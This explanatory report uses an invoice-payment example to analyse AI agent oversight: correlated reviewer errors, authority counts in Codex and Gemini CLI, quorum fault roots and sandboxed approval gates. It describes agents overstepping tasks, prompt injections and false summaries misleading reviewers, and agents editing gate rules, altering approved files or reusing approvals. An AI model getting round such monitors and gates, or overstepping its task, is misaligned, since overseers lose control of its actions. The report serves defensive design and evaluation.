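Writing the rules in a different formal language seems to make shared errors slightly less common. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications, which are statements precise enough for a computer to check. Among pairs in which both specifications were wrong, the two had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time when written in one formal language and 21.9% when written in two. On another set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both specifications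 in a pair came from the same description, so an error in that description would have affected both.

Knight and Leveson described two earlier attempts to deal with this in N-version programming. In one, a single person wrote the specification in three languages, and they called the resulting independence "syntactic only". In the other, researchers wrote two independent specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone programmed from them, which exposed errors in the specifications. The invoice company could use the second method. If accounts payable wrote the posting rules and internal control wrote the approval rules, comparing them might show that only one set requires a call to the supplier about a new account.

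### Starting the approver in a fresh context

A company could also keep one model and start the approver in a new conversation, so that it does not see the posting agent's reasoning. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and each contained five planted errors.

Song scored each review from 0 to 100, combining how many planted errors it found with how many of its complaints were correct. Reviews by the same model averaged 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the session that had produced the work, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, so the test changed two things at once. Asking for another review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7, significantly worse than the fresh review,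 which counts against asking an approver to look again in the same conversation.

Changing the model had a larger effect. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 64 of the 150 planted errors. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did one of the two reviews, the pair found 85. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. A cheaper model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the model that had written the work.

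The 21-error gap is uncertain for other reasons. An automatic program identified which errors each review had found, partly by comparing Korean keywords. In that run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of their findings. Song also could not check the same-model records against the model's original output.

A fresh context can still remove a particular shared dependency, such as a false note in the conversation or a posting agent's argument for its own payment, but it doesn't remove the model's own errors. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

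### How a common cause changes the numbers

Suppose the posting agent makes an error on 2% of invoices and the approving agent misses 10% of errors. Out of 10,000 invoices, 200 contain an error. If the agents fail independently, the approver misses 20 of these, so 0.2% of all invoices are wrong and still get paid.

Now suppose that 30% of the posting agent's errors have a cause that always makes the approver miss them too, such as a bad rule in their common template. All 60 of those errors pass. The approver also misses 10% of the other 140, so 74 errors pass in total, or 0.74% of invoices. That is nearly four times the 20 that would pass if the approver missed 10% of all errors.

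In general, the share of invoices that are wrong and still pass is

e × (s + (1 − s) × m),

where e is the posting agent's error rate, s is the share of its errors with a common cause, and m is the share of the remaining errors that the approver misses. The table keeps e at 2% and changes the other two:

| Illustrative case | Errors with a common cause (s) | Other errors missed (m) | Wrong invoices paid per 10,000 |
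|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0% | 10% | 20 |
| Common cause | 30% | 10% | 74 |
| Common cause, better approver | 30% | 5% | 67 |
| Fewer common causes | 10% | 10% | 38 |
| Different but weaker model | 20% | 25% | 80 |

Making the approver twice as good at catching the other errors lowers the number of bad invoices that get through by only seven, because the 60 with a common cause still pass. Reducing the common causes lowers it by 36. The last row shows how switching to a different model could let more bad invoices through. The new approver shares fewer blind spots with the posting agent, but it misses so many other errors that the total rises.

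The 30% does not come from a study, and it cannot be compared with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. A closer comparison is Gorbett and colleagues' finding that when the more accurate of two models wrongly accepted a claim, the other also accepted it about 60% of the time. In the invoice example with a common cause, the approver misses 37% of the errors (74 of 200).

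A company could overlook the approver's 37% miss rate if its staff tested the approver on invented mistakes unlike the ones the posting agent makes. The approver may miss only 10% of those. To find the 37% rate, the company has to test the approver on errors the posting agent actually made.

The calculation also assumes that errors are honest mistakes and occur at a steady rate. A thief can try different kinds of invoices until one gets past both agents and then send more of that kind, so the approver's average performance offers little protection against such a thief.

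## Counting the participants an action requires in three coding agents

An approving agent's accuracy matters only for payments that cannot go through without its approval. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check whether an action needs an approver, by counting how many participants a system needs to produce a given result.

They applied it to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. In each, a language model edits files and runs commands on a computer. Some settings require the agent to get consent from a person or a second model before it acts, which creates an initiator and an approver, as in the invoice example.

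### How the count works

A person or an AI agent counts as a participant if the system grants them authority and an observer can tell which contributions are theirs. Code that applies fixed rules is part of the product's configuration, so it does not count as a participant.

Chen and colleagues drew up a fixed list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, deploying a program or giving someone access to a document. Each entry specifies a result, regardless of which tool produces it. Replacing a credential, for example, counts as done only when the new credential is active and the old one is retired.

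For each outcome, the researchers looked for every minimal group, meaning a set of participants who can bring the outcome about together but would fail if any one of them were missing. They illustrate this with a bank that wants to compensate a client:

- If the case handler has no access to payments, no group can pay the client.
- If the case handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a minimal group.
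- If the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer must approve it, the minimal group is the two of them.

If several groups of participants could each achieve the same outcome, the count is the size of the smallest group. If a bank normally requires two people to make a payment but has an emergency procedure that one person can use, the count for that payment is one.

Two figures then summarise each configuration:

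system authority = achievable outcomes / 599

authority separation = sum of the smallest group sizes / achievable outcomes

In its approval modes, Codex can achieve 597 of the outcomes. One participant is enough for 318 of them and the other 279 need two, so authority separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467.

The researchers identified the groups by reading the source code of a fixed version of each product and running controlled trials with synthetic data. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves, so the figures show whose consent an action needs but not how often a reviewer would refuse it.

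### What the three products require

The researchers tested 13 configurations. Some had identical results, and the table combines those:

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
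| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

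In one of Codex's approval modes the user reviews requests, and in another a model does. The main effect of the third mode, "Full Access", is to remove the reviewer, so the agent can do everything on the list alone. This mode adds only two outcomes, fewer than its name suggests.

In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool. Yet Plan and Build achieve the same 537 outcomes, each with one participant, because the restriction blocks a tool without blocking the result. An auditor of the invoice system should therefore check whether the posting agent can cause a payment, even if it has no tool called "release payment".

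Gemini CLI's modes differ in how often the user has to confirm an action. According to Google's *Policy engine*, the default mode requires confirmation for most tools that write data, Auto-edit approves some of those automatically, and Yolo approves every tool. Conseca, an optional model reviewer, adds a participant to all but 11 of the outcomes. In the default mode, this raises the average number of participants from 1.857 to 2.837 without changing what Gemini CLI can achieve. Most outcomes in that mode then need the agent, Conseca and the user.

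The average can be misleading on its own. Gemini CLI's Plan mode is by far the most restrictive configuration in the table, but its average is lower than the default mode's because the calculation excludes outcomes that nobody can achieve.

The counts are also upper limits. If there is an overlooked way to achieve an outcome, that outcome might need fewer participants than reported, but not more. Finding one participant who can make a payment alone therefore settles whether one is enough, but an auditor who finds none may have missed one.

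### Replication and separation

Chen and colleagues describe adding an agent to a system as authority replication when the new agent can perform the same action alone, and as authority separation when the action requires the new agent to take part.

The extra agents these products start mostly have the same authority as the main agent. In Codex, a new agent inherits the main agent's permissions and approval settings, so it can do alone whatever the main agent can. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for searching code, but it can achieve all 537 outcomes by itself. Gemini CLI's helpers vary more. One matches the main agent in every mode that includes it, another can only read and search, and a third, which answers questions about the product, can achieve none of the listed outcomes.

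The researchers also score each participant. For every outcome, a participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if there is no such group. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Codex's approval modes, the main agent scores

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

Starting ten more agents would not lower this score of 0.764, and each new agent would have the same score. Adding a required reviewer does lower an agent's score. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, for example, turning on Conseca lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

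A reviewer may also be able to act on its own. Codex's model reviewer can achieve 134 of the outcomes alone, although 104 of these involve only reading. The invoice company would face an equivalent risk if its approving agent also had permission to post invoices, since that agent could then enter an invoice and approve it.

### What the reviewing models receive

The products differ in what they show the reviewing model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. The main agent works inside a sandbox with fixed limits on file and network access, and the reviewer decides whether to allow actions that would cross those limits.

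The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning, so the reviewer shares much but not all of the main agent's context. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

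OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is consistent with the AuthorityLens results, where Codex gets the same scores whether a person or a model reviews its requests.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate model call for review. The main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Many requests to leave the sandbox are mundane, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was careless.

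The reviewer's performance on dangerous requests is more informative. In synthetic tests, it rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its task and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks of three kinds. However, Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Codex interrupts an agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The manager in Anthropic's shop had no such limit to protect it when the shopkeeper kept arguing for an exception.

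According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, Conseca uses a language model to write and enforce rules for tool use based on the user's prompt. If the prompt is the only basis for the rules, text planted in a file should have little influence on them. Conseca is off by default, so the higher averages in the table apply only to users who turn it on.

Claude Code, which Chen and colleagues did not test, gives its reviewer less of the agent's context than Codex does. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for its action, and text planted in a file or web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. When Anthropic included those messages and results, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that overstepped their task.

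The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent asks to cancel a particular job, the reviewer doesn't know whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. An invoice approver built this way would see the bank account in the payment request but not the supplier's file, so it would need its own access to that file.

When one agent delegates a task to another in Anthropic's system, the second agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message, so a reviewer watching only the second agent would wrongly treat the task as authorised by a person. Anthropic therefore also reviews the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the reviewer can still see that it came from an agent. An approving agent in the invoice system could make the same mistake if it treated "approve this invoice" from the orchestrator as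 an instruction from the finance department.

Anthropic's reviewer model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. People aren't necessarily stricter, since users accept 93% of the requests Claude Code shows them. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that model review would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

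### How many participants the invoice needs

The invoice company would need its own list of outcomes, because only two of the 599 are business commitments: placing an order and cancelling it. The average across the rest could be good even if one agent can make a payment alone.

If a language model drives the orchestrator and can call the payment tool under either agent's identity, one participant is enough to make the accounting system pay the $48,000.

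Replacing that orchestrator with ordinary code would not necessarily help. If the code sends an approval after every posting, the posting agent's decision is the only one that matters, and the count is still one. The count rises only when the accounting system insists on a decision from someone else:

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can pay the invoice | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator can use both identities | The orchestrator | 1 |
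| Each agent has its own credential and the accounting system requires both | The posting agent and the approving agent | 2 |
| A second approving agent can stand in for the first | The posting agent and either approver | 2 |
| Both approving agents must consent | The posting agent and both approvers | 3 |

The second approver adds protection only in the last row. In the third row, it gives a thief another agent to try.

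Changing a supplier's bank details should be a separate entry on the company's list, because if the posting agent can do that alone, it may be able to redirect a payment that both agents have properly approved.

The method's main limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it counts each reviewer as a separate participant "regardless of its independence or diligence". They also normally treat giving an agent its task as preparation, so the count would omit an orchestrator that wrote the only summary for both agents in the second row of the table.

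The Bybit transfer required three signers, so its count would have been three, but one altered web page deceived all of them. The Codex reviewer may have a similar weakness. Vaughan, a practitioner, argues in the blog post *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that the reviewer relies on the same conversation history and tools as the agent it reviews, so one false tool result could mislead both.

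## Counting the faults that can corrupt an approval

Vaughan's post takes its title from *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a September 2026 paper by Jun He and Deying Yu of the company OpenKedge. A quorum is a group of reviewers large enough to authorise an action. AuthorityLens counts the participants an action needs, while He and Yu count the separate faults needed to get a bad action approved. Three reviewers who all read the same false report count as three participants, but that one fault can mislead them all.

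### Reviewers who follow the rules and are wrong together

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) had described this kind of failure two months earlier. Computer scientists have long designed voting protocols for networks in which some machines may lie, collude or send contradictory messages. These protocols work if the number of such machines stays below a limit, and they assume that every other machine applies the rules correctly. A language model can break that assumption without misbehaving, because it can sign in properly, answer on time and vote once but still approve something it should have refused.

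In the paper's example, an operator asks to give a deployment account write access to a production system that it could previously only read. Several reviewers follow the procedure, examine the request and approve it, although the change crosses a boundary the system was supposed to maintain. These reviewers are "honest" only in that they obey the voting protocol.

If the reviewers make different mistakes, the request may stall, but a common-mode failure gets it approved. According to He and Yu, shared evidence is one possible cause of such a failure.

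Their July design has this dependency. It gives every reviewer the same package of evidence so that all the votes counted are about the same facts, but any error in the package reaches every reviewer. The September paper offers a way to measure this exposure.

### Fault roots and the structural cut

A fault root is an original cause of error, such as a stale measurement, a poisoned search result or a broken tool. He and Yu begin with a list of roots, B. For each root c, they record D(c), the set of reviewers it can reach. They add one root per reviewer for errors that only that reviewer makes.

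The calculation needs the approval rule too. If an action requires three approvals out of five, any three reviewers form a group that can authorise it. The structural cut, κ, is the smallest number of roots that together reach every member of at least one such group:

κ = min |C|, over all C ⊆ B such that W ⊆ ⋃ D(c) for some authorising group W, where the union runs over every root c in C.

Suppose two of the five reviewers read the same database and the other three each use a separate source. A fault in the database reaches only two reviewers, so a bad approval needs a second fault and the cut is two. If a third reviewer switches to the database, one fault reaches enough reviewers to cause a bad approval, and the cut falls to one.

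A cut of two means that no single fault on the list can produce a bad approval. This guarantee requires that every bad approval stem from a listed fault, that the record of whom each fault reaches be complete, and that the calculation use the rule the system enforces.

The cut does not give the probability that an approval is correct. A false report might reach three reviewers and fool none of them. He and Yu therefore define a second number, the fewest faults that would actually produce an unsafe action. Under the three conditions, this number is never smaller than the structural cut.

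Finding the exact cut can take too much computation to be practical when there are many reviewers and roots. For two or three agents, a short program can try every combination.

### Why more reviewers may not help

The cut can be one no matter how many reviewers there are. Let Q be the set of all reviewers, and suppose that one root c reaches them all, so that Q ⊆ D(c). Every authorising group W is part of Q, so W ⊆ Q ⊆ D(c) and therefore κ = 1. The cut is still one if c reaches only enough reviewers to satisfy the rule.

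Adding reviewers cannot raise the cut if the number of required approvals stays the same. Suppose the roots in C reach everyone in an authorising group W. After the company adds reviewers, the members of W can still authorise the action, and the same roots still reach them. If Q′ is the larger set of reviewers, then

κ(Q′) ≤ κ(Q).

Adding a reviewer can even lower the cut. If two reviewers use separate sources and both must approve, the cut is two. If a third reviewer joins who reads the same source as the first, and two approvals are still enough, one fault in that source can produce both approvals, so the cut drops to one.

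The cut also cannot exceed the number of required approvals, because that many individual errors are always enough to approve a bad payment. A company that wants a cut of three must require at least three approvals and keep the reviewers' evidence separate. However, each additional required reviewer can also block a good payment by mistake.

Overlaps are easy to miss when reviewers combine several sources. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example with three observations and three conclusions, each conclusion based on a different pair of observations. A standard method of counting separate paths through the evidence gives three, although any two conclusions share an observation. With invoices, the observations could be a purchase order, a supplier's file and a letter from the bank, with each of three reviewers relying on a different pair. Each document would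 reach two reviewers, so under a two-of-three rule the cut is one, because a single faulty document could corrupt the approval.

### The invoice as a rule that needs both agents

The counts below apply He and Yu's definition to invoices, which their paper does not discuss. Suppose the accounting system pays the $48,000 only if both the posting agent and the approving agent consent. The two agents together are then the only group that can authorise the payment.

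If both agents rely on the orchestrator's summary of the supplier's email, a false summary reaches both, so the cut is one. If instead the posting agent checks the purchase order and the approving agent opens the supplier's file directly, a fault in either record reaches only one agent, so the cut is two. A thief who gets a false invoice past the posting agent must also corrupt the supplier's file or rely on the approving agent making a separate error.

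But if both agents run on one model, a fault in that model reaches both of them, so adding the model to the list of causes returns the cut to one. The evidence is as separate as before, and the cut falls only because the list had left out a shared cause. He and Yu prove that recognising another shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it.

| Arrangement | Shared root on the list | Cut |
|---|---|---|
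| Both agents read one email summary | The summary | 1 |
| One reads the purchase order, the other the supplier's file | None | 2 |
| Separate records, with the common model added to the list | The model | 1 |
| Separate records and different models | None | 2 |
| Separate records and models, but one orchestrator supplies both records | The orchestrator | 1 |

AuthorityLens would count two participants in every row.

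The list also has to include where each record came from. If a clerk updated the supplier's file last week from an earlier email by the same thief, the invoice and the file may both come from the thief's emails, so one deception can mislead both agents even though they open different records.

Both agents must also see the proposed payment, including the thief's account number. He and Yu treat the proposed action as the thing under review, not as evidence for it, so sharing the action does not by itself reduce the cut. But if the payment request includes free text copied from the invoice, a prompt injection in that text could reach both agents, and the list would need a root for the injection.

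The structural cut can also understate how many faults it takes to corrupt an approval. If an approver reads both the summary and the supplier's file and refuses to pay when they differ, a false summary alone would not get the payment through. The cut is nonetheless one, because the summary reaches both agents.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) proposes a different count, the "authority cut", which is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a false authorisation that passes the system's checks. For the invoice it is two, regardless of what the agents read. The paper assumes that nobody shares credentials and that honest signers do not sign unsupported false claims. Two agents under one Entra blueprint would break the first assumption. One false summary undermines the second, because the approver signs a false claim that looks well supported, even though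 no attacker controls the approver.

### The simulated comparison

He and Yu used a simulation to compare four arrangements of three reviewers. In each run with a fault, the program corrupted one cause and then decided at random, with a set probability, whether each reviewer it reached would fail. These are the shares of such runs that ended in an unsafe approval:

| Models | Evidence | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
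|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

With shared evidence, the cut was one under both rules. With separate evidence, the cut was two under the majority rule and three under unanimity. When the program injected no fault, unsafe approvals stayed below 1% in every arrangement.

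These rates follow from the probabilities that He and Yu chose. Let p be the chance that corrupted evidence fools a reviewer who sees it. If all three reviewers see it, the chance that it fools at least two of them is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 0.94, this gives 99.0%, which matches the rate the paper calculates for one kind of fault, corrupted observations. The chance that such a fault fools all three is p³, or 83%. The overall unanimity rate is lower because some other faults in the comparison had a smaller p.

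After a convincing false report, a single reviewer would be wrong 94% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong even more often, because a majority vote is more likely than a single reviewer to produce whichever answer each reviewer already favors.

When the evidence is separate, the corrupted report reaches only one reviewer, and the bad action usually passes only if another reviewer makes a mistake despite having good evidence. Suppose, as an illustration, that this happens 4% of the time. The chance of a bad majority is then about

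0.94 × (1 − 0.96²) = 7.4%,

close to the simulated 6.7%. The chance that all three approve is 0.94 × 0.04², or about 0.15%. These failures do not contradict a cut of two or three, since the other reviewers' own mistakes count as additional faults.

Separate evidence also made problems easier to notice. Reviewers using the same model disagreed in about 26% of cases when they shared evidence and in about 91% when they had separate evidence. A company could treat disagreement as a reason to investigate the source, even when the majority gave the right answer.

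### Larger groups in the simulation

He and Yu also varied the number of reviewers, using 450 unsafe proposals for each arrangement:

| Reviewers | Approvals needed | Reviewers the fault reaches | Cut | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 100.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% |
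| 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 100.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2% |

Seven reviewers who shared one source did no better than one reviewer. In the group of three, giving one reviewer separate evidence helped only a little, because the fault still reached the other two, whose votes were enough for approval.

In the group of five with a cut of two, the fault supplied two of the three necessary approvals, and one ordinary mistake could supply the third. That arrangement failed 11.6% of the time, while every tested arrangement with a higher cut failed less than 0.2% of the time, according to the paper's text. In the comparison of four arrangements, a cut of two had a 6.7% failure rate. Because the same cut can have different failure rates, a company cannot convert a cut directly into an error rate.

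### What the simulation left out

These runs used no language models. He and Yu report 8,400 "reviewer calls" for each of the four arrangements, but the program simulated the reviewers with random draws at preset probabilities. Using different models made almost no difference because a model was little more than a label in the program.

He and Yu also excluded faults in a shared model from the comparison. They acknowledge that if the three reviewers used one model with separate evidence, such a fault would reach all three and reduce the arrangement's cut from two to one. Another part of the simulation, which also relied on programmed probabilities, included a shared fault in the reviewers' computation or prompts. Two-of-three voting then produced unsafe approvals 82.2% of the time, compared with 94.0% to 99.6% for shared faults in observations, retrieval, tools or derived documents.

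The two identical 6.7% results don't show that a second model is useless, because the comparison left out the faults that a second model could help with. Measurements of real models' errors are a better guide to that benefit. The argument about the approver's evidence is sounder because it relies less on the chosen probabilities. If an approver sees only a false summary, switching models does not give it the supplier's old account number to compare.

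He and Yu wrote a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one, to find out how real models behave. Each task has three packages of evidence, any one of which is enough to decide the case if it is accurate. In the unsafe tasks, the first package is false and the other two are true.

One task proposes deleting a copy of a database that is still answering three queries. The false package lists no queries, while the network records and the database's status show activity. Another group of tasks is more like the invoice example. In these, a summary of an access request cites an invented emergency, which the reviewer could check against the incident system's record. Each reviewer would see only the proposed action, a standard prompt and one package.

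The paper specifies this test but does not run it. Vaughan mistakenly describes the simulated rates as results from the 120 tasks. The post also gives 0.1% as the rate for different models with separate evidence under two-of-three voting. The correct rate is 6.7%, and the 0.1% applies to unanimity.

### Later tests with language models

He and Yu's later paper, *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), describes a related prototype that checks whether an action has the evidence its policy requires. The prototype allowed no harmful effects in 390 trials, while a simpler policy check let through a case that the researchers had designed so that the witnesses shared a fault. The trials tested the software and did not compare language models.

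The November paper did use language models, on incidents written for that study. In its main example, a database's primary server stops answering queries. The server may have crashed, or a network fault may have cut it off while it keeps running. If an agent promotes a backup while the original is still running, both servers may act as the primary.

The system in the paper counts the independent sources that support the promotion, however many agents recommend it. If five agents all cite the same failed query, that is one source. The count rises to three if even a single agent finds support in the query, a separate management connection and the store that records which server is in charge. Fixed code checks the agents' claims against signed measurements, so an agent cannot add a source just by claiming that it exists.

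He and Yu compared three arrangements on 36 incidents, with five repetitions of each: one Claude Sonnet agent, five Sonnet agents, and a mixed team of three Claude models and two instances of GPT-5.6. All three were subject to the same checks. Where the system's assumptions held, none of them got an unsafe action through in 155 attempts. The single agent completed 43 of 45 justified repairs, with both failures on one incident, and each team completed all 45. The teams took about four to six times as long as the single agent.

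This suggests that one agent with good sources can do nearly as well as five, at least behind such checks. It does not show how often models approve a bad action when they all read the same false report, because the checks would have stopped many of those approvals. In a separate run without the checks, a single scripted agent and a three-of-five majority with the same measurements each let through six unsafe actions in 31 cases. Those agents were ordinary programs, so this result does not answer the question for language models either. The researchers wrote and labelled all the incidents themselves.

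### Faults missing from the list

Five of the 36 incidents were designed to break the system's assumptions. In one, the map of sources placed a measurement in the wrong fault domain, the group of sources that can fail together. Across these five incidents, the single agent got unsafe actions through in 11 of 25 runs, the mixed team in 16 and the five Sonnet agents in 20. A larger team probably had more chances for a member to propose the unsafe action and supply evidence for it. Extra agents may therefore add risk when the map is wrong.

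An incomplete list of faults can also make an approver look safer than it is. He and Yu's *Cognitive Admission Control* defines the cut as infinite when no listed fault can reach an authorising group. If the invoice company recorded nothing about its approving agent's sources, the formula would therefore rate the pair's protection as unlimited. To prevent this, the paper requires a deployment to reject a reviewer whose dependencies are unknown. *Before Agents Act* (2026) likewise gives every source at least one fault of its own, because a source with no listed faults would have "artificial epistemic independence".

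In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu propose a controller that treats unknown dependencies as shared. It calculates the cut when it chooses the reviewers, using the sources they are supposed to read, and again after they vote, using the sources they actually read. These sources can differ if, for example, the supplier's file is unavailable when the invoice arrives and the approving agent falls back on the orchestrator's summary. The second calculation would then give a cut of one, and a controller that required two would refuse the payment even though both agents had approved it.

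## An approval gate outside the agent's reach

A controller that can refuse a payment gives little protection if the agents can edit its rules or forge its records. Jing's design, modeled on the Three Departments of historical China, includes an approval gate built to prevent this. The tests involved commands and files, not payments, but a posting agent could try the same methods to get its own invoice approved: changing the rules, altering the request after approval, or reusing an old approval.

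### Where the four roles sit

Jing divides the work among four roles:

- Planner: drafts an action, such as deleting a file.
- Policy gate: compares the action with a fixed policy, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- Executor: has the privileges to carry out the action and checks the approval again before doing so.
- Auditor: regularly reviews the ledger, a log of decisions and actions, and reports anything unresolved.

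The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules and no language model. If it sends a request to a person and nobody answers in time, it blocks the action.

Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or that an attacker controls it through a prompt injection. Such an agent could add a rule that permits any action, or forge an approval in the ledger. An operating-system sandbox therefore prevents the agent from writing to the gate, its policy file, the ledger or the auditor. The planner can stay within the agent's reach because it only makes proposals. The executor makes the last check, so it needs the same protection as the gate.

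Even with the agent kept out of it, the ledger lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns. A log that both a posting agent and an approving agent write to could lose the record of an approval in the same way.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also checks each action against a policy before it runs, but its gate is closer to the agent. Microsoft's *Architecture* puts the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code. An agent that ran its own code there could presumably interfere with the gate. For high-security use, Microsoft recommends a separate container for each agent, with the gate inside. Separate containers would help keep the posting agent away from the approving agent's gate, but each agent would still share a container with its own gate.

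### One approval for one exact action

In Jing's system, an approval covers only the exact file that the gate reviewed. The gate records the file's hash, and the executor recomputes it before running the file. If the agent has changed anything, the hashes don't match and the executor refuses to run it. Each approval also works only once, and the executor itself records that it has been used.

Jing added both restrictions after tests showed the need for them. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven trials, a file changed after approval and the new version deleted a decoy planted for the test. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, but blocked 100% after Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Reviewing the design had not revealed either fault.

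For the $48,000 invoice, the approval would have to cover the amount, the supplier, the account number and the invoice itself. If the posting agent then changed the account number, the approval would no longer apply. Similarly, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of European payment rules, requires the code that authenticates a payment to be specific to its amount and payee, and requires the payer to know both.

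The approver must see the content it approves. The Bybit signers did not. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how 15 language models judged requests from an agent. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the harmful requests. When they saw a card that trusted code had produced from the actual request, they refused 98%. With the cards, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The accounting system could produce such a card from the payment record for the approving agent, without using the orchestrator's summary.

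Single-use approvals do not always prevent a second payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. A system that records only the token used for the first transfer may issue a new one and send another $500.

Agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 test runs where the outcome of an action was uncertain. Xu and colleagues prevent double payment by keeping a lasting record of the original decision and how many times the action may happen. Every token depends on that record. The payment system must also recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of paying again.

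### What the gate and the sandbox stopped

Jing wrote 313 test cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a harmful action past the rules. The rest tested misuse of approvals and faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system, though some could not accept every kind of request.

The table shows four of these variants and three language models whose only protection was an instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. The attack rates for the variants cover the 117 attempts that could have run.

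| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Deployed version, with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the instruction | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the instruction | 94.9% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the instruction | 100% | 0% |

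The sandbox accounts for the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. Checking the file's hash before execution did not affect these attacks, because the check protects against changes made after approval. With the check, the system blocked 90.3% of such changes, up from 61.3%.

The sandbox also caused all the wrong refusals. It blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks after the gate had allowed them, because it let the agent write in a smaller area than the gate did. An invoice system could have the same problem if the approving agent and the accounting system had different payment limits.

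The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox, not from running every attack. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 66 of them gave a usable test. Five of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted, so the close match between the totals is weak evidence that the simulation was accurate.

A comparison with the real sandbox on and off is better evidence. Removing the sandbox allowed 45 of 88 attacks that it had blocked, and no attack succeeded only with the sandbox on. However, one of the five attacks that succeeded despite the sandbox deleted a file outside the agent's permitted work area.

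### Models told to seek approval

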